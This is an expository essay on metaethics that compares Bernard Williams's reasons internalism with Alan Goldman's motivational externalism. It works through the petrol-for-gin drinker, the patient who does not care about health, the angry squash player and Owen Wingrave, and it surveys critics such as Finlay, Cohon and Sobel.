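# Can a moral reason exist without a desire? Williams and Goldman on internal reasons and moral motivation

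## Reasons, desires and two different internalisms

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Philosophers disagree about whether people can have a reason to do something that serves nothing they care about. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) argued in a short 1979 paper that they cannot. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, counts that paper among the most influential in ethics. Alan H. Goldman, an American philosopher who has defended a similar view since 2005, also claims that a rational person can judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. This claim about moral judgment belongs to a separate debate from the claim about reasons, but both debates use the words "internalism" and "externalism", so readers easily confuse them.

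### What counts in favour and what moves

Someone at a dinner thinks of a joke. The fact that it is funny counts in favour of telling it, and the fact that it will embarrass another guest counts against. Both facts are *normative reasons*, because each supports a course of action without settling what to do. Whether the person ought to tell the joke depends on which reason outweighs the other. The outline of this example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016).

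Suppose the joker keeps quiet because of the guest's embarrassment. The embarrassment is then also the joker's *motivating reason*, the consideration that explains what the joker did. If the joker kept quiet only because the boss had just walked in, the embarrassment still counted against the joke but did not explain the silence. Parfit gives a case with both kinds of mismatch. A man jumps into a canal because he wrongly believes that he has good reason to, so he has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. The canal is frozen, which is a normative reason not to jump, but it does not move him because he has not looked closely and does not know about the ice.

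Here, as in most of the literature, "reason" without a qualifier means a normative reason. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, a view that is compatible with tying reasons closely to desires. In *Reason Internalism*, Goldman (2005) holds that reasons are states of affairs, never desires, but that a state of affairs gives someone a reason only if it connects with a motivation the person already has.

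### Reasons internalism and judgment internalism

A callous joker might not care about the guest's feelings, about seeming kind, or about anything else that silence would serve, even after thinking clearly. Would the guest's embarrassment still be a reason for this joker not to tell the joke?

*Reasons internalism* implies that it does not. According to this view, all reasons for action are internal, meaning that they depend on the agent's *motivational set*. This is Williams's name for everything that can move a person to act, including loyalties and projects as well as desires. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams (1995) argues that someone has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". Such a route consists of correct reasoning and imagination, free of false belief. The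 person need not feel moved now, since he may be ignorant or may not have thought the matter through. *Reasons externalism* denies reasons internalism, holding that at least some reasons apply to a person whatever is in his motivational set. The guest's embarrassment might well be one of them.

Other writers use "reasons internalism" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), a separate entry on internal and external reasons, treats it as a family of views that each link reasons to some fact about motivation. Some versions base reasons on the motivations a person actually has. Others base them on what would move the person under special conditions, such as full information, perfect rationality or ideal virtue, and the choice of conditions matters a lot. An ideally virtuous joker would mind embarrassing the guest, so on the virtue version the callous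 joker has a reason to keep quiet. And if "rational" means "moved by all the reasons one has", then the thesis that reasons would move a rational person is trivially true and rules out nothing. Williams also considers what would happen under better conditions, in which the person deliberates well, but his view is controversial because he requires the deliberation to start from the person's actual motivational set.

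A different question is whether the callous joker could sincerely say that telling the joke would be wrong and still be wholly indifferent. On the stronger version of *judgment internalism*, a sincere moral judgment necessarily moves the person who makes it, at least to some degree. An indifferent joker is therefore either insincere or does not understand what "wrong" means. The weaker version makes this claim only about rational people, which allows that someone who is depressed or weak-willed may judge sincerely without being moved. Neither version requires the moral motive to outweigh other motives, so a joker who feels slightly reluctant but tells the joke anyway is not a counterexample.

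*Motivational externalism* is the denial of judgment internalism. Its defenders think that a moral judgment moves only those who also have some further concern, such as sympathy or a wish to do the right thing. On their view, the connection between judgment and motivation is not necessary, though it may be very reliable and may even rest on deep features of human nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) allows. The test case is the *amoralist*, someone who makes moral judgments but is not moved by them at all, which motivational externalists think is possible.

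Reasons internalism, then, is a claim about what it takes for a consideration to be a reason for someone. Judgment internalism is a claim about what it takes for a state of mind to be a moral judgment. A philosopher can combine either answer on the first matter with either answer on the second:

| | Judgment internalism | Motivational externalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons internalism** | The callous joker has no reason to keep quiet, and cannot (at least if rational) sincerely think the joke wrong and stay unmoved. *Open to a noncognitivist with a desire-based view of reasons* | The callous joker has no reason to keep quiet, and can sincerely think the joke wrong and stay unmoved. *Goldman* |
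| **Reasons externalism** | The callous joker can have a reason to keep quiet, and cannot (at least if rational) sincerely think the joke wrong and stay unmoved. *Michael Smith, on the definition used here* | The callous joker can have a reason to keep quiet, and can sincerely think the joke wrong and stay unmoved. *Russ Shafer-Landau* |

Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments express desires or similar attitudes, not beliefs. If they are right, anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment is already motivated, but it remains open what people have reason to do. By contrast, *Shafer-Landau and Moral Realism*, a discussion of Russ Shafer-Landau's 2003 defence of objective moral facts, attributes to him externalism about both moral motivation and reasons.

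Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) did much to shape the debate about judgment, is hard to place in the table. He ties a person's reasons to what that person would desire with full information and no conflicting desires, so the encyclopedia entry on internal and external reasons counts him as an internalist of a sort. But he also expects that everyone would end up with the same desires under those conditions, wherever they started. If so, nobody's reasons depend on their actual motivational set, which puts Smith in the lower row.

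Moving from one internalism to the other requires an extra premise, for instance that judging an act wrong includes judging that one has a reason not to do it. That premise is open to doubt, because someone might think it right to keep a promise without considering whether that gives her a reason to keep it, or might believe, correctly or not, that rightness and reasons are separate.

### Two theories named after Hume

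Two further theses are named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, though scholars dispute whether he held either. According to the *Humean theory of motivation*, belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. The belief that the joke will embarrass the guest can keep the joker quiet only if the joker also has something like a wish to spare the guest. According to the *Humean theory of reasons*, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of their desires, and that desire is the source of the reason.

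The Humean theory of motivation concerns what produces action, so it belongs to psychology in a broad sense. The Humean theory of reasons concerns what counts in favour of action. Smith accepts the theory of motivation but rejects the theory of reasons. The reverse combination is also consistent, because even if belief alone could move someone to act, a Humean about reasons could still insist that the person had acted without a reason. One familiar argument connects the two theories by claiming that a person can have a reason only if he could be moved to act on it, that only desire makes this possible, and that reasons therefore require desires. Many readers have found this argument in Williams's 1979 paper, but Finlay thinks they have misread the paper.

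The Humean theory of motivation also does not settle the dispute over moral judgment. Noncognitivists can accept both the theory and judgment internalism, since they hold that a moral judgment already expresses a desire. Shafer-Landau rejects both the Humean theory and judgment internalism.

The Humean theory of reasons is a narrow form of reasons internalism. Williams remarks that "desire" can serve as a formal label for everything in the motivational set, but he warns that the label may make people forget how varied the contents are. Finlay reports that many commentators call Williams's theory desire-based despite his disclaimers. That description is misleading if the set includes every disposition that bears on what a person could be moved to do.

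### Three claims that cannot all be true

Much of the interest in these theories comes from a clash between three claims, each of which many people find attractive:

1. Reasons depend on desires: a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of that person's.
2. If an act is wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it. The name for this claim is *moral rationalism*.
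3. Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever that person desires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the clash with Hitler's order of genocide. Suppose that the order served some of his desires and frustrated none. The third claim implies that it was still wrong. The second then implies that Hitler had a reason not to give it, and the first that he had some desire that holding back would have served. But the example stipulates that he had no such desire. More generally, the first two claims together imply that no act is wrong for a person who lacks a suitable desire, which the third denies. Any two of the claims are consistent with each other. Replacing "desire" with Williams's broader motivational set does not help, because reasons would still depend on what a person is actually like, and people differ in their loyalties and emotions as much as in their desires.

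Philosophers have tried each way out:

- Relativists such as Gilbert Harman drop the third claim and let what is wrong for a person vary with that person's makeup.
- Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce also drop it, because they think that moral claims presuppose external reasons, that there are none, and that moral claims are therefore false.
- Philippa Foot, in 1972, dropped moral rationalism: an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it.
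- Many others, Smith among them, drop the first claim.

### Where Williams and Goldman stand

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) distinguishes two readings of sentences of the form "A has a reason to do such and such". On the internal reading, the sentence is false if A has no motive that the action would serve, while on the external reading the lack of such a motive doesn't make it false. Williams is a reasons internalist because he concludes that external statements, once clearly isolated, are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

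The paper takes no side on judgment internalism. Williams grants that believing some consideration is a reason to act already gives a person a motivation to act, and calls this claim plausible so long as it leaves room for weakness of will. But that concession is about beliefs about reasons. Williams declines to assume that "A ought to" means the same as "there is a reason for A to", and says that he will not discuss "ought" further. He also points out that statements about external reasons need not have anything to do with morality. The paper therefore doesn't support motivational externalism. If anything, Williams's concession would imply a form of judgment internalism if we added the premise that to judge an act wrong is to believe that one has a reason against it.

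Williams comes closest to Goldman in the questions and answers at the end of the paper. He says that one cannot necessarily show that a person with only egoistic motives is irrational in not pursuing other ends, and that the trouble with such a person "is not characteristically irrationality". This answer concerns people who lack a motive, and leaves open whether they could sincerely judge their own conduct wrong and remain indifferent.

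Many writers date the paper to 1980, an error Finlay traces to the source note in *Moral Luck*, the 1981 collection in which Williams reprinted it. The formula about a sound deliberative route comes from *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), reprinted in *Making Sense of Humanity* (1995). In a 2001 postscript to the original paper, written for Millgram's anthology *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, Williams denied that every rational person's motivational set contains moral considerations.

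Goldman takes positions in both debates. *Reason Internalism* defends what he calls strong internalism about reasons. (Goldman's *Curriculum Vita* dates it to 2005, but an online catalogue gives 2007.) His book *Reasons from Within* and an article, "Desires and Reasons", followed in 2009. Sinclair, in *Review of Alan H. Goldman Reasons from Within (OUP 2009)*, quotes the book's central definition, in which F stands for a broad area of concern such as morality, prudence or art. Someone has an F reason to do something if he is *F-minded*, meaning that he has concerns of that kind, and if, because of those concerns, awareness of the relevant fact would motivate him to do it if he were rational. On this definition, the guest's embarrassment gives a morally minded joker a moral reason to keep quiet but gives the callous joker none, though Goldman allows that there may *be* a moral reason that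 the callous joker does not *have*.

Goldman made the claim about judgment a year later, in *Is Moral Motivation Rationally Required?* (2010). He answers the title's question "No", arguing that explicit judgments of right and wrong need not motivate rational people. A companion article of the same year develops the argument through Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. A rational person who judged an act wrong and was not moved would be a counterexample to the weaker version of judgment internalism, and so to the stronger version too. Goldman's view of reasons does not show that such a person is possible, so he has to argue for that separately. His views of reasons and of judgment both also rely on an account of desire, which he gave in most detail in *What desires are, and are not* (2017).

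## The drinker who mistakes petrol for gin: Williams's test for having a reason

Near the start of *Internal and external reasons*, Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and uses the case to improve a crude theory of reasons.

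### The simplest model and how the case breaks it

According to the crude theory, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of his desires. Williams calls this the "sub-Humean model" because Hume's own views were more complicated. In a second version, it is enough that he *believes* the act would serve his desire.

If every desire gives rise to a reason, the drinker has a reason to drink petrol on either version. He has one on the second version whatever the first implies. On the first, his desire for gin gives him no reason to drink petrol, because petrol will not satisfy it. But he also wants to drink what is in this bottle, and drinking it would satisfy that desire.

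Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol. It is more natural to say that he mistakenly thinks he has one. But if he drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, and the explanation has the same form it would have had if the bottle had contained gin. This matters to Williams because he thinks that if there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act for them, and the reasons must then figure in some correct explanation of what they do. One could therefore just stipulate that the drinker has a reason.

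Williams refuses to stipulate that the drinker has a reason to drink the petrol, because that would make internal reasons a matter of explanation only, with no bearing on whether the person is rational. Philosophers would then look for another kind of reason that does bear on rationality, but Williams thinks internal reasons already do. The drinker could conclude for himself, by deliberating, whatever an observer can truly say about his reasons. So he has a motivating reason to drink the petrol but no normative one, although he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

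The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Finlay's reading of Williams, on which a reason is a fact that would explain why a person was motivated if he were free of error and ignorance and deliberated soundly. A reason can therefore be the kind of thing that explains action and still differ from what actually explains it. Without his error, the drinker would put the bottle down because it contains petrol.

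### Four propositions about internal reasons

Williams builds his better theory from four propositions.

*(i) A statement that someone has an internal reason is false if his motivational set contains nothing suitable.* If the man did not want gin, or anything else a gin and tonic would bring him, he would have no internal reason to mix one, even from real gin. This is true by definition, but it does not settle the case, because he does want gin.

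*(ii) An element of the set gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would help to satisfy it.* The proposition has two clauses because the drinker's desire can be described in two ways. He wants to drink what is in this bottle, but only because he is wrong about the contents. He also wants gin, which involves no mistake, but he is wrong to think that drinking from this bottle would satisfy that desire. Either way, he has no reason to drink from it. The proposition concerns false belief, not bad taste or imprudence, so it does not exclude a desire for real gin, even if the man would be better off without that desire.

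*(iii) People can be wrong about their own internal reasons.* They can believe they have reasons that they lack, as the drinker does, and they can have reasons they don't know about. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, takes Williams to think that the drinker has a reason not to drink, but cannot act on it until he learns about the petrol. Williams adds, without drawing an exact line, that the unknown fact must bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person does. If a bottle of real gin stands behind the petrol, we might well say that the man has a reason to reach behind it. If a stranger three streets away would gladly give him gin, we would more likely say that he *would* have a reason to go there if he knew.

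A person may also be ignorant of something in his own motivational set. Suppose the man wants gin because he unconsciously misses his dead father, who used to drink it. His longing may help to explain why he drinks, but it gives him no reason to drink, because drinking gin is not a sensible way to get his father back. In such cases, Williams says, the act may be related to the desire "only symbolically".

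*(iv) People can discover their internal reasons by deliberating.* If the man sniffs the bottle, he can work out that he has a reason to leave it alone. People may also discover a reason to do something that they ought not to do overall. If the bottle had contained gin and the man had been about to drive, he would have had a reason to drink and a stronger reason not to.

### What deliberation starts from

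What these propositions imply depends heavily on what belongs to the motivational set and what counts as deliberating from it. Williams takes a broad view of both. Besides ordinary desires, the set can include dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties to particular people, and projects the person is committed to. None of these has to be selfish. Tubert's examples are an ambition to be a great writer, a love of jogging, fierce patriotism and a craving for chocolate ice cream.

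Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues that on Williams's theory, a person's motivations can shape his deliberation without his thinking about them. This is Queloz's answer to the worry that the theory makes moral thinking self-absorbed, as if a person had to consult his own wishes before helping anyone. He may simply think that every human being deserves equal consideration, and this thought may move him only because of what he cares about. Queloz compares the motivations to eyes, which we need in order to see but which do not appear in our visual field. Williams made much the same point in his 2001 postscript, where he wrote that the relevant disposition just *is* a disposition to think "that is a reason for me" to do something, and to act on the thought.

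### What deliberation can do

On the sub-Humean model, an act connects with a desire by causing its satisfaction. Williams, who credits the point to the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, thinks that merely discovering that an act would cause something one wants is not yet practical reasoning. A clear example of practical reasoning is working out which means would be the most convenient, cheapest or most pleasant, because then other elements of the motivational set guide the choice. He also allows several kinds of deliberation that have little to do with means:

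- **Ordering in time.** A man who wants both to drink gin and to drive home can satisfy both desires if he drives first.
- **Weighing.** When two things that a person cares about conflict irresolvably, he can consider which matters more to him. Williams denies that this requires a common quantity, such as pleasure, of which each would supply some amount.
- **Finding what would constitute an end.** Someone who wants an entertaining evening still has to decide what would make for one. A concert would not be a means to such an evening in the way that a bus is a means to the concert.
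- **Imagination.** A person may lose the desire for something on picturing more concretely what it would be like, or may come to want something that had never appealed to him.

Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, gives an everyday example of the last kind. You might have a reason to take up bird-watching even if you don't feel inclined to, because you would find it worthwhile if you paid more attention to what it involves and how well it fits your other interests. Smith, in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, points out that knowledge and imagination have separate roles in Williams's account. That seems right, since you could know every relevant fact about bird-watching without having pictured yourself doing it.

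Deliberation can thus add desires to the motivational set and remove them, so Williams warns against thinking of the set as fixed. But if imagination counts as part of deliberation, it is hard to say where deliberation stops, since a novel or a religious experience can also leave people with new desires. Williams concedes that there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration, or even conversion. He regards this vagueness as a merit of his account, because he thinks practical reasoning is exploratory and imaginative and a theory of it should preserve the vagueness. The drawback is that it will sometimes be vague whether a person has a reason.

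Bagley also distinguishes what someone *could* conclude by sound deliberation from what he *would* conclude. The same person may be able to soundly reach any of several conclusions, each giving a consideration a different weight, and there may be no fact about which one he would reach. Bagley infers that in such cases it is also indeterminate how strong a reason the consideration gives him.

Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, objects that Williams cannot leave sound deliberation entirely vague. To have any content, the theory must rule out some changes of desire as unsound. Williams would not count being carried away by a family's moving rhetoric as sound deliberation, and Lillehammer asks what makes it unsound. If the standards of soundness depend on the person's own desires, someone could make a hopeless principle sound merely by endorsing it. One such principle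 is to act only on false beliefs, which nobody could follow without true beliefs about which of his beliefs are false. Suppose instead that the standards hold whatever the person desires. Deliberating is something people do, so Lillehammer infers that people would then have reasons to deliberate in certain ways regardless of their desires, and these would be external reasons.

The second half of this dilemma is more serious, but it assumes that a standard for deliberating well is also a reason to deliberate. An internalist can deny that. The rules of arithmetic do not depend on anyone's wishes, yet someone with no use for a sum may have no reason to work it out. Lillehammer argues more convincingly that Williams needs to explain more fully what the standards are.

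### The patient who does not care about health

The drinker wants something that he has no reason to drink. Williams also considers people who need something and do not want it. It is natural to say that a patient has a reason to take the medicine he needs simply because he needs it. Williams thinks that this does not follow, and that the patient has no internal reason to take the medicine if three conditions all hold:

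1. He really has no interest in getting what he needs.
2. His lack of interest does not result from a false belief.
3. He could not come to be interested by deliberating, in any of the ways just described, from the motivations he has.

The conditions are hard to meet. A patient who refuses the medicine because he wrongly thinks it is useless fails the second. A patient who doesn't care about health for its own sake but longs to see his daughter married next year fails the third, as does one who would change his mind if he vividly imagined being bedridden. Williams stresses that we are likely to think only seldom that we know the conditions hold. Even when a patient consistently and persuasively denies any interest in his health, people who insist that he has a reason to take the medicine may be assuming that "really at some level he must want to be well". If so, they are still talking about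 an internal reason. If they insist without that assumption, they must mean an external reason, and Williams argues later in the paper that there are none.

Many philosophers find this verdict hard to accept, and cases about a person's own future make it harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who will travel to Israel in six months and will then regret not knowing any Hebrew, but who now cares about neither the language nor the regret. Critics object that this person surely has a reason to start learning. An internalist can look for some present concern that learning Hebrew would serve, and most real people have one. But if the traveller has none, the internalist has to say that there is no reason yet, which even people who reject desire-independent moral reasons may find hard to believe.

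### The later formula

According to *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter in a book on his philosophy, Williams came to prefer the condensed wording of his 2001 postscript, which says that a person has a reason to do something only if "there is a sound deliberative route" to doing it from his motivational set. The drinker has no such route to drinking the petrol, because it would have to depend on a false belief. The patient has no such route to taking the medicine either, if he meets all three conditions.

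Williams presents his "only if" formula as "at least a necessary condition" of having a reason, so it does not imply that everyone with a suitable route has one. Critics of desire-based theories often cite people with bizarre desires, such as a craving to eat a saucer of mud. These people are a problem for the sub-Humean model, which implies that they have a reason to eat mud, but they are not counterexamples to Williams's formula. A counterexample would be someone who has a reason to do something but has no sound route to doing it.

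### The squash player who should not shake hands

An angry squash player may be such a person. In a case Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson, a player is so furious after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Losers normally cross the court to shake the winner's hand, but if she gets that close, she will not be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. It seems obvious that she has a reason to stay away and calm down.

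One way to apply Williams's formula is to imagine an idealised version of the player, who deliberates soundly, and ask what *she* would be moved to do. This is the *example model*, or exemplar model. The idealised player is calm, so she would walk over and shake hands. The real player then appears to have a reason to do the same, which is bad advice because it could end in an assault. The model also misses the real player's reason to leave, which is the danger that she will hit someone. The idealised player is in no such danger, so it cannot move her to leave.

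The mistake is an instance of the *conditional fallacy*, a name that goes back to a 1978 article by Robert Shope. A theory commits this fallacy if it identifies a person's reasons with what would move her under certain conditions, even though she has some of those reasons only because the conditions do not hold. In Tubert's simpler example, an ignorant person may have a reason to seek information, but a fully informed version of her would not need to.

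Williams knew of the problem and used it against John McDowell, who had proposed that a person's reasons depend on what would move someone ideally virtuous. Williams replied that a man who knows he has poor self-control has good reason to avoid some things that a temperate person could safely do. McDowell cannot ask what a virtuous person would do in the weak man's circumstances if these include the weakness, because a virtuous person cannot be in them. A similar objection applies to Williams's own formula, since some people have certain reasons precisely because they cannot deliberate soundly.

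In Smith's repair, the *advice model*, we ask what the idealised player would want the real player to do in the real player's situation, rather than what the idealised player would do in her own. The idealised player knows about the real player's temper and would want her to walk off the court. This fits a 2001 passage that Queloz quotes, in which Williams compares the internalist's stance to that of an imaginative and informed adviser who takes seriously the words "If I were you".

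The adviser still needs to know which of the person's desires to respect. If she respected all of them, she would advise the drinker to drink the petrol. Tubert proposes that she should take as given only the person's abilities and *unmotivated* desires, those that do not rest on other desires. The man's desire for a gin and tonic may be unmotivated. His desire to drink from this bottle is motivated by his desire for gin and his belief that the bottle contains it, and the adviser can dismiss it because the belief is false. She might tell him to buy some gin instead.

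The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Smith's essay collection, *Ethics and the A Priori*, defends the example model. It argues that an idealised self must be similar enough to the real person to count as the same person, so she might understand the player's anger and set a suitable example by leaving the court quietly and with dignity. But if the idealised player leaves only to show the real one how to behave, she has already formed a view about what the real one should do, so her example is a form of advice.

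Tubert discusses a more serious objection from Robert Johnson, that internalism was supposed to connect reasons with motivation, but the advice model connects them with advice instead. David Sobel adds that the danger of hitting the opponent may move neither the real player, who is too angry to notice it, nor the idealised player, who is in no danger of doing so. If so, the danger is a reason that explains nobody's action, and the advice model loses the link between reasons and explanation that Williams started from. Tubert answers that it is enough if, in some possible situation, the player has the same basic desires and capacities and leaves because of the danger. This is plausible for the squash player, since furious people do sometimes notice that they are about to do something terrible and walk away.

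Sobel's other, harder example is a taste that is worth experiencing once but that nobody wants to experience again. Only people who have lost the motive to try it can appreciate what makes it worth trying. Tubert replies that a trusted friend could persuade someone who has never tasted it to try it. That would give her a motive, though arguably one that came from the friend's word and not from the taste itself.

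The repair also leaves it unclear why the idealised player would want anything for the real one, a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Bedke (2010), in *Rationalist restrictions and external reasons*. She is calm and well informed, but she might still be indifferent to her angrier self, or despise her. We could specify that a good adviser always wishes the other person well, but then the player's reasons would depend partly on a benevolence that we had written into the adviser, and that might have no source in the player's own motivational set. Bedke doubts that any appeal to rationality will give internalists what they want. He argues that, on the conception of rationality they need in order to rule out external reasons, it is extremely implausible that people have reasons only for what they could rationally reach from their actual motivations. On other conceptions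 that claim may be true, but it is compatible with external reasons.

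## Owen Wingrave and the army: Williams's argument against external reasons

After using the drinker and the patient to explain internal reasons, Williams argues that there are no external ones. His example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten made into an opera. All of Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family tell him that he must join the army too, because family pride requires it. Owen has no motivation to enlist. He hates everything about military life, and enlisting would serve none of his desires.

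In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams imagines Owen's family saying that there is a reason for him to enlist. People who say that the patient has a reason to take his medicine may be assuming that he secretly wants to be well, but Owen's family don't assume that he has any such hidden desire. They would stand by their claim even if they knew that Owen could not reach the decision to enlist by sound deliberation from his motivational set. They think the family's military tradition is a reason for Owen whatever he cares about, so they are claiming that he has an external reason.

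### The argument step by step

1. If something is a reason for action, then someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain the action.
2. An external reason cannot explain an action by itself. If the tradition is a reason for Owen, it was already a reason while he was unmoved, and only something that motivates a person can explain what he intentionally does.
3. Some psychological link is therefore missing, and the obvious candidate is belief. Owen might enlist because he has come to believe that the tradition is a reason for him to do so.
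4. Owen was unmoved before, and this belief would move him. So in coming to believe it, he must acquire a new motivation.
5. He must acquire it in the right way, by coming to believe the claim because he is considering the matter correctly. The claim that he has an external reason therefore implies that if he deliberated correctly he would be moved to enlist, whatever motivations he started with.
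6. But Owen has nothing to deliberate *from*. If a sound route led from his existing motivations to enlisting, he would have an internal reason. If there is no such route, he cannot reach the new motivation by deliberating.

Williams concludes that very probably all claims about external reasons are false.

Williams concedes that an Owen who believed family honour was a reason to enlist would have an internal reason, because he would already be disposed to approve of soldiering, to have certain feelings about it and to act accordingly. Williams infers that we learn nothing distinctive about external reasons by studying someone who already believes in them, so we have to ask how an unconvinced Owen could come to believe in one. His family might persuade him with a moving speech, but that would not satisfy a defender of external reasons, who wants Owen to be convinced because the family are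 right.

Williams requires Owen to reach his new motivation by deliberating. *Are External Reasons Impossible?* (Cohon 1986) defends this requirement against the objection that it is unfair, since nobody has to deliberate in order to want a gin and tonic. The drinker has no reason to mix a gin and tonic until he wants one, and wanting it gives him the reason. Owen supposedly has his reason *before* he wants to enlist, so something else must make it true that he has it. Williams thinks the only plausible candidate is that correct deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist.

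A defender of external reasons might reply that every rational person has a general disposition to do whatever he believes he has reason to do. Owen would then need no prior interest in the army or family honour, because believing that he had a reason to enlist would be enough to move him. Williams answers that this disposition explains how the belief would move Owen, but not what he would be believing or how it could be true. If the belief is that correct deliberation would move him to enlist, a desire that takes effect only once he holds that belief can't make it true.

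In a passage that Finlay quotes, Jay Wallace objects that the disposition is meant to explain how a belief about reasons can move people, not to settle what the belief is about. That seems right, but it leaves Williams's question about the content of the belief unanswered.

### Where "possible" changes its meaning

Most commentators read the paper as giving the familiar argument from the Humean theory of motivation to the Humean theory of reasons. The argument's premises are that a person has a reason to do something only if he could be moved to do it, and that he could be moved to do it only if he has a suitable desire.

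Saying that Owen *could* be moved means that he *would* be moved under certain conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two premises need different conditions. If the condition is that he is fully rational, the premise that reasons require the possibility of being moved is very plausible, and many believers in external reasons accept it. But the premise about desire then implies that a fully rational Owen could be moved only by desires that the real Owen has. Critics can deny this, because the real Owen might fall short of full rationality by lacking some desire.

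Suppose instead we mean that Owen would be moved under some conditions in which he keeps his actual psychology. This makes the premise about desire more plausible. But the other premise then implies that a consideration is a reason for Owen only if something in his actual psychology could move him to act on it, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Finlay finds a second ambiguity in "motivational set", which could cover only desires and states much like them, or every disposition that bears on what a person could be moved to do. Combining the two ambiguities gives four versions of the argument, each of which assumes something that a critic can reject:

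| "Owen could be moved" means | The set contains only desires and similar states | The set contains every disposition to be moved |
|---|---|---|
| He would be moved if he were ideally rational | Assumes that becoming rational could not give Owen a desire unconnected with those he has | Assumes that Owen is already disposed to be moved by whatever would move him if he were rational |
| He would be moved if he deliberated soundly | Assumes that belief cannot motivate without desire, and that deliberating cannot create a wholly new desire | Makes the premise about motivation trivial, so the premise about reasons has to assume the conclusion |

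The versions in the bottom row also need a defence of the claim that reasons depend on what sound deliberation could achieve. Many people think their moral and prudential reasons do not depend on this. It is also not obvious that deliberation could never create a new desire. Wallace notes that whether it could is a question about causes, which nobody can settle by reflecting on the concepts.

Cohon finds a similar shift in the word "motivates". Williams says that nothing can explain an intentional action except something that motivates the person to do it. This sounds undeniable if it means that some inner cause must have got him to act. But it creates a difficulty for external reasons only if it means that the cause must have been an element of his motivational set. Williams cannot fall back on the everyday meaning of "motivates", since people with internal reasons often feel no push to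 act either. A man who does not know that there is gin behind the petrol may have an internal reason to reach for the gin but no impulse to do so.

Cohon also gives examples of intentional actions that serve nothing in the motivational set. A man makes a packed lunch out of habit, forgetting that he plans to eat in a restaurant the next day. A woman works out some compound interest because a hypnotist has told her to at a certain signal. These examples may not be much of a problem for Williams, because a habit could count as part of the motivational set if the set includes dispositions. Cohon adds that if we broaden the set to include beliefs as well, the two sides have hardly anything left to disagree about.

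Cohon raises a more damaging objection to the last step, the claim that Owen has nothing to deliberate from. Cohon argues that because Williams sets no precise limits on what counts as rational deliberation, he cannot rule out an imaginative process that counts as rational and produces a motivation without starting from an earlier one.

### Reasons as explanations

Finlay, who thinks the usual reading is mistaken, takes Williams to begin with a claim about what "a reason for action" means. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that a person's reasons for an action are the desires and beliefs that cause it, and that they both explain the action and, in a sense, justify it. The drinker is a problem for this view, because what explains his drinking the petrol does not count in favour of it. According to Finlay, Williams solves this by adding a condition, so that to believe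 a fact is a reason for you to do something is to believe that it explains why you would be moved to do it if you deliberated soundly. Finlay adds that a reason *for Owen* must be an explanation that Owen himself could discover by deliberating.

Owen's family are claiming that their military tradition explains why he would be moved to enlist if he deliberated soundly, and that it does so independently of anything in his motivational set. This claim is false because what a person would be moved to do after deliberating always depends partly on his own psychology.

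This argument does not need the Humean theory of motivation. The motivational set can include all of Owen's dispositions, even any disposition to be moved by belief alone. Finlay thinks the argument is strongest when the set is as broad as possible.

Finlay's reading also makes better sense of Williams's reply about the general disposition to follow reasons. If Owen has this disposition and his family convince him that the tradition is a reason to enlist, he will enlist. But he will be moved by his belief that the tradition is a reason, and not by the tradition itself, so the tradition does not explain his enlisting in the way a reason must. The same disposition would make him respond to anything else he came to regard as a reason, such as the colour of the barracks. Finlay compares the proposal to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

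The argument now depends almost entirely on the claim about meaning, which Finlay considers its weakest point. Even if every reason is an explanation of something, it need not explain why a person would act. It might explain why to act, or what would be good about acting, which is closer to Finlay's own view. The family could then say that their tradition explains what would be good about Owen's enlisting. They may be wrong, but nothing in Owen's psychology shows that they are.

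Williams also has to explain why we should imagine Owen with his errors corrected but not with better morals or more concern for his future. He answers that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, complains that Williams gives no argument for this, though he demands one from anybody who says the same about morality. Even if every rational deliberator has this interest, it does not follow that sound deliberation requires correct information. If all rational people wanted to look at great works of art, sound deliberation would still not have to take place in front of them. Sobel agrees that sound deliberation requires knowing the facts, but thinks this claim needs a different defence.

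Finlay offers an argument on Williams's behalf. We tell people about their reasons to influence them, so we have to appeal to a standard they can be expected to accept. Telling an amoralist what she would do if she cared about morality puts no pressure on her, whereas telling her what she would do if she made no mistakes might. This is a fair account of why people give each other reasons, but it is weaker as an argument about which statements of reasons are true, because a statement can be true of someone it cannot influence.

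The evidence about what Williams intended is mixed. In 1989 he wrote that "It must be a mistake simply to separate explanatory and normative reasons", which fits Finlay's reading well. But in 1995 he wrote that John McDowell had set out the main argument, and critics of Finlay have taken him to be endorsing the usual reading. Finlay replies that McDowell's statement of the argument is vague and largely repeats Williams's own words.

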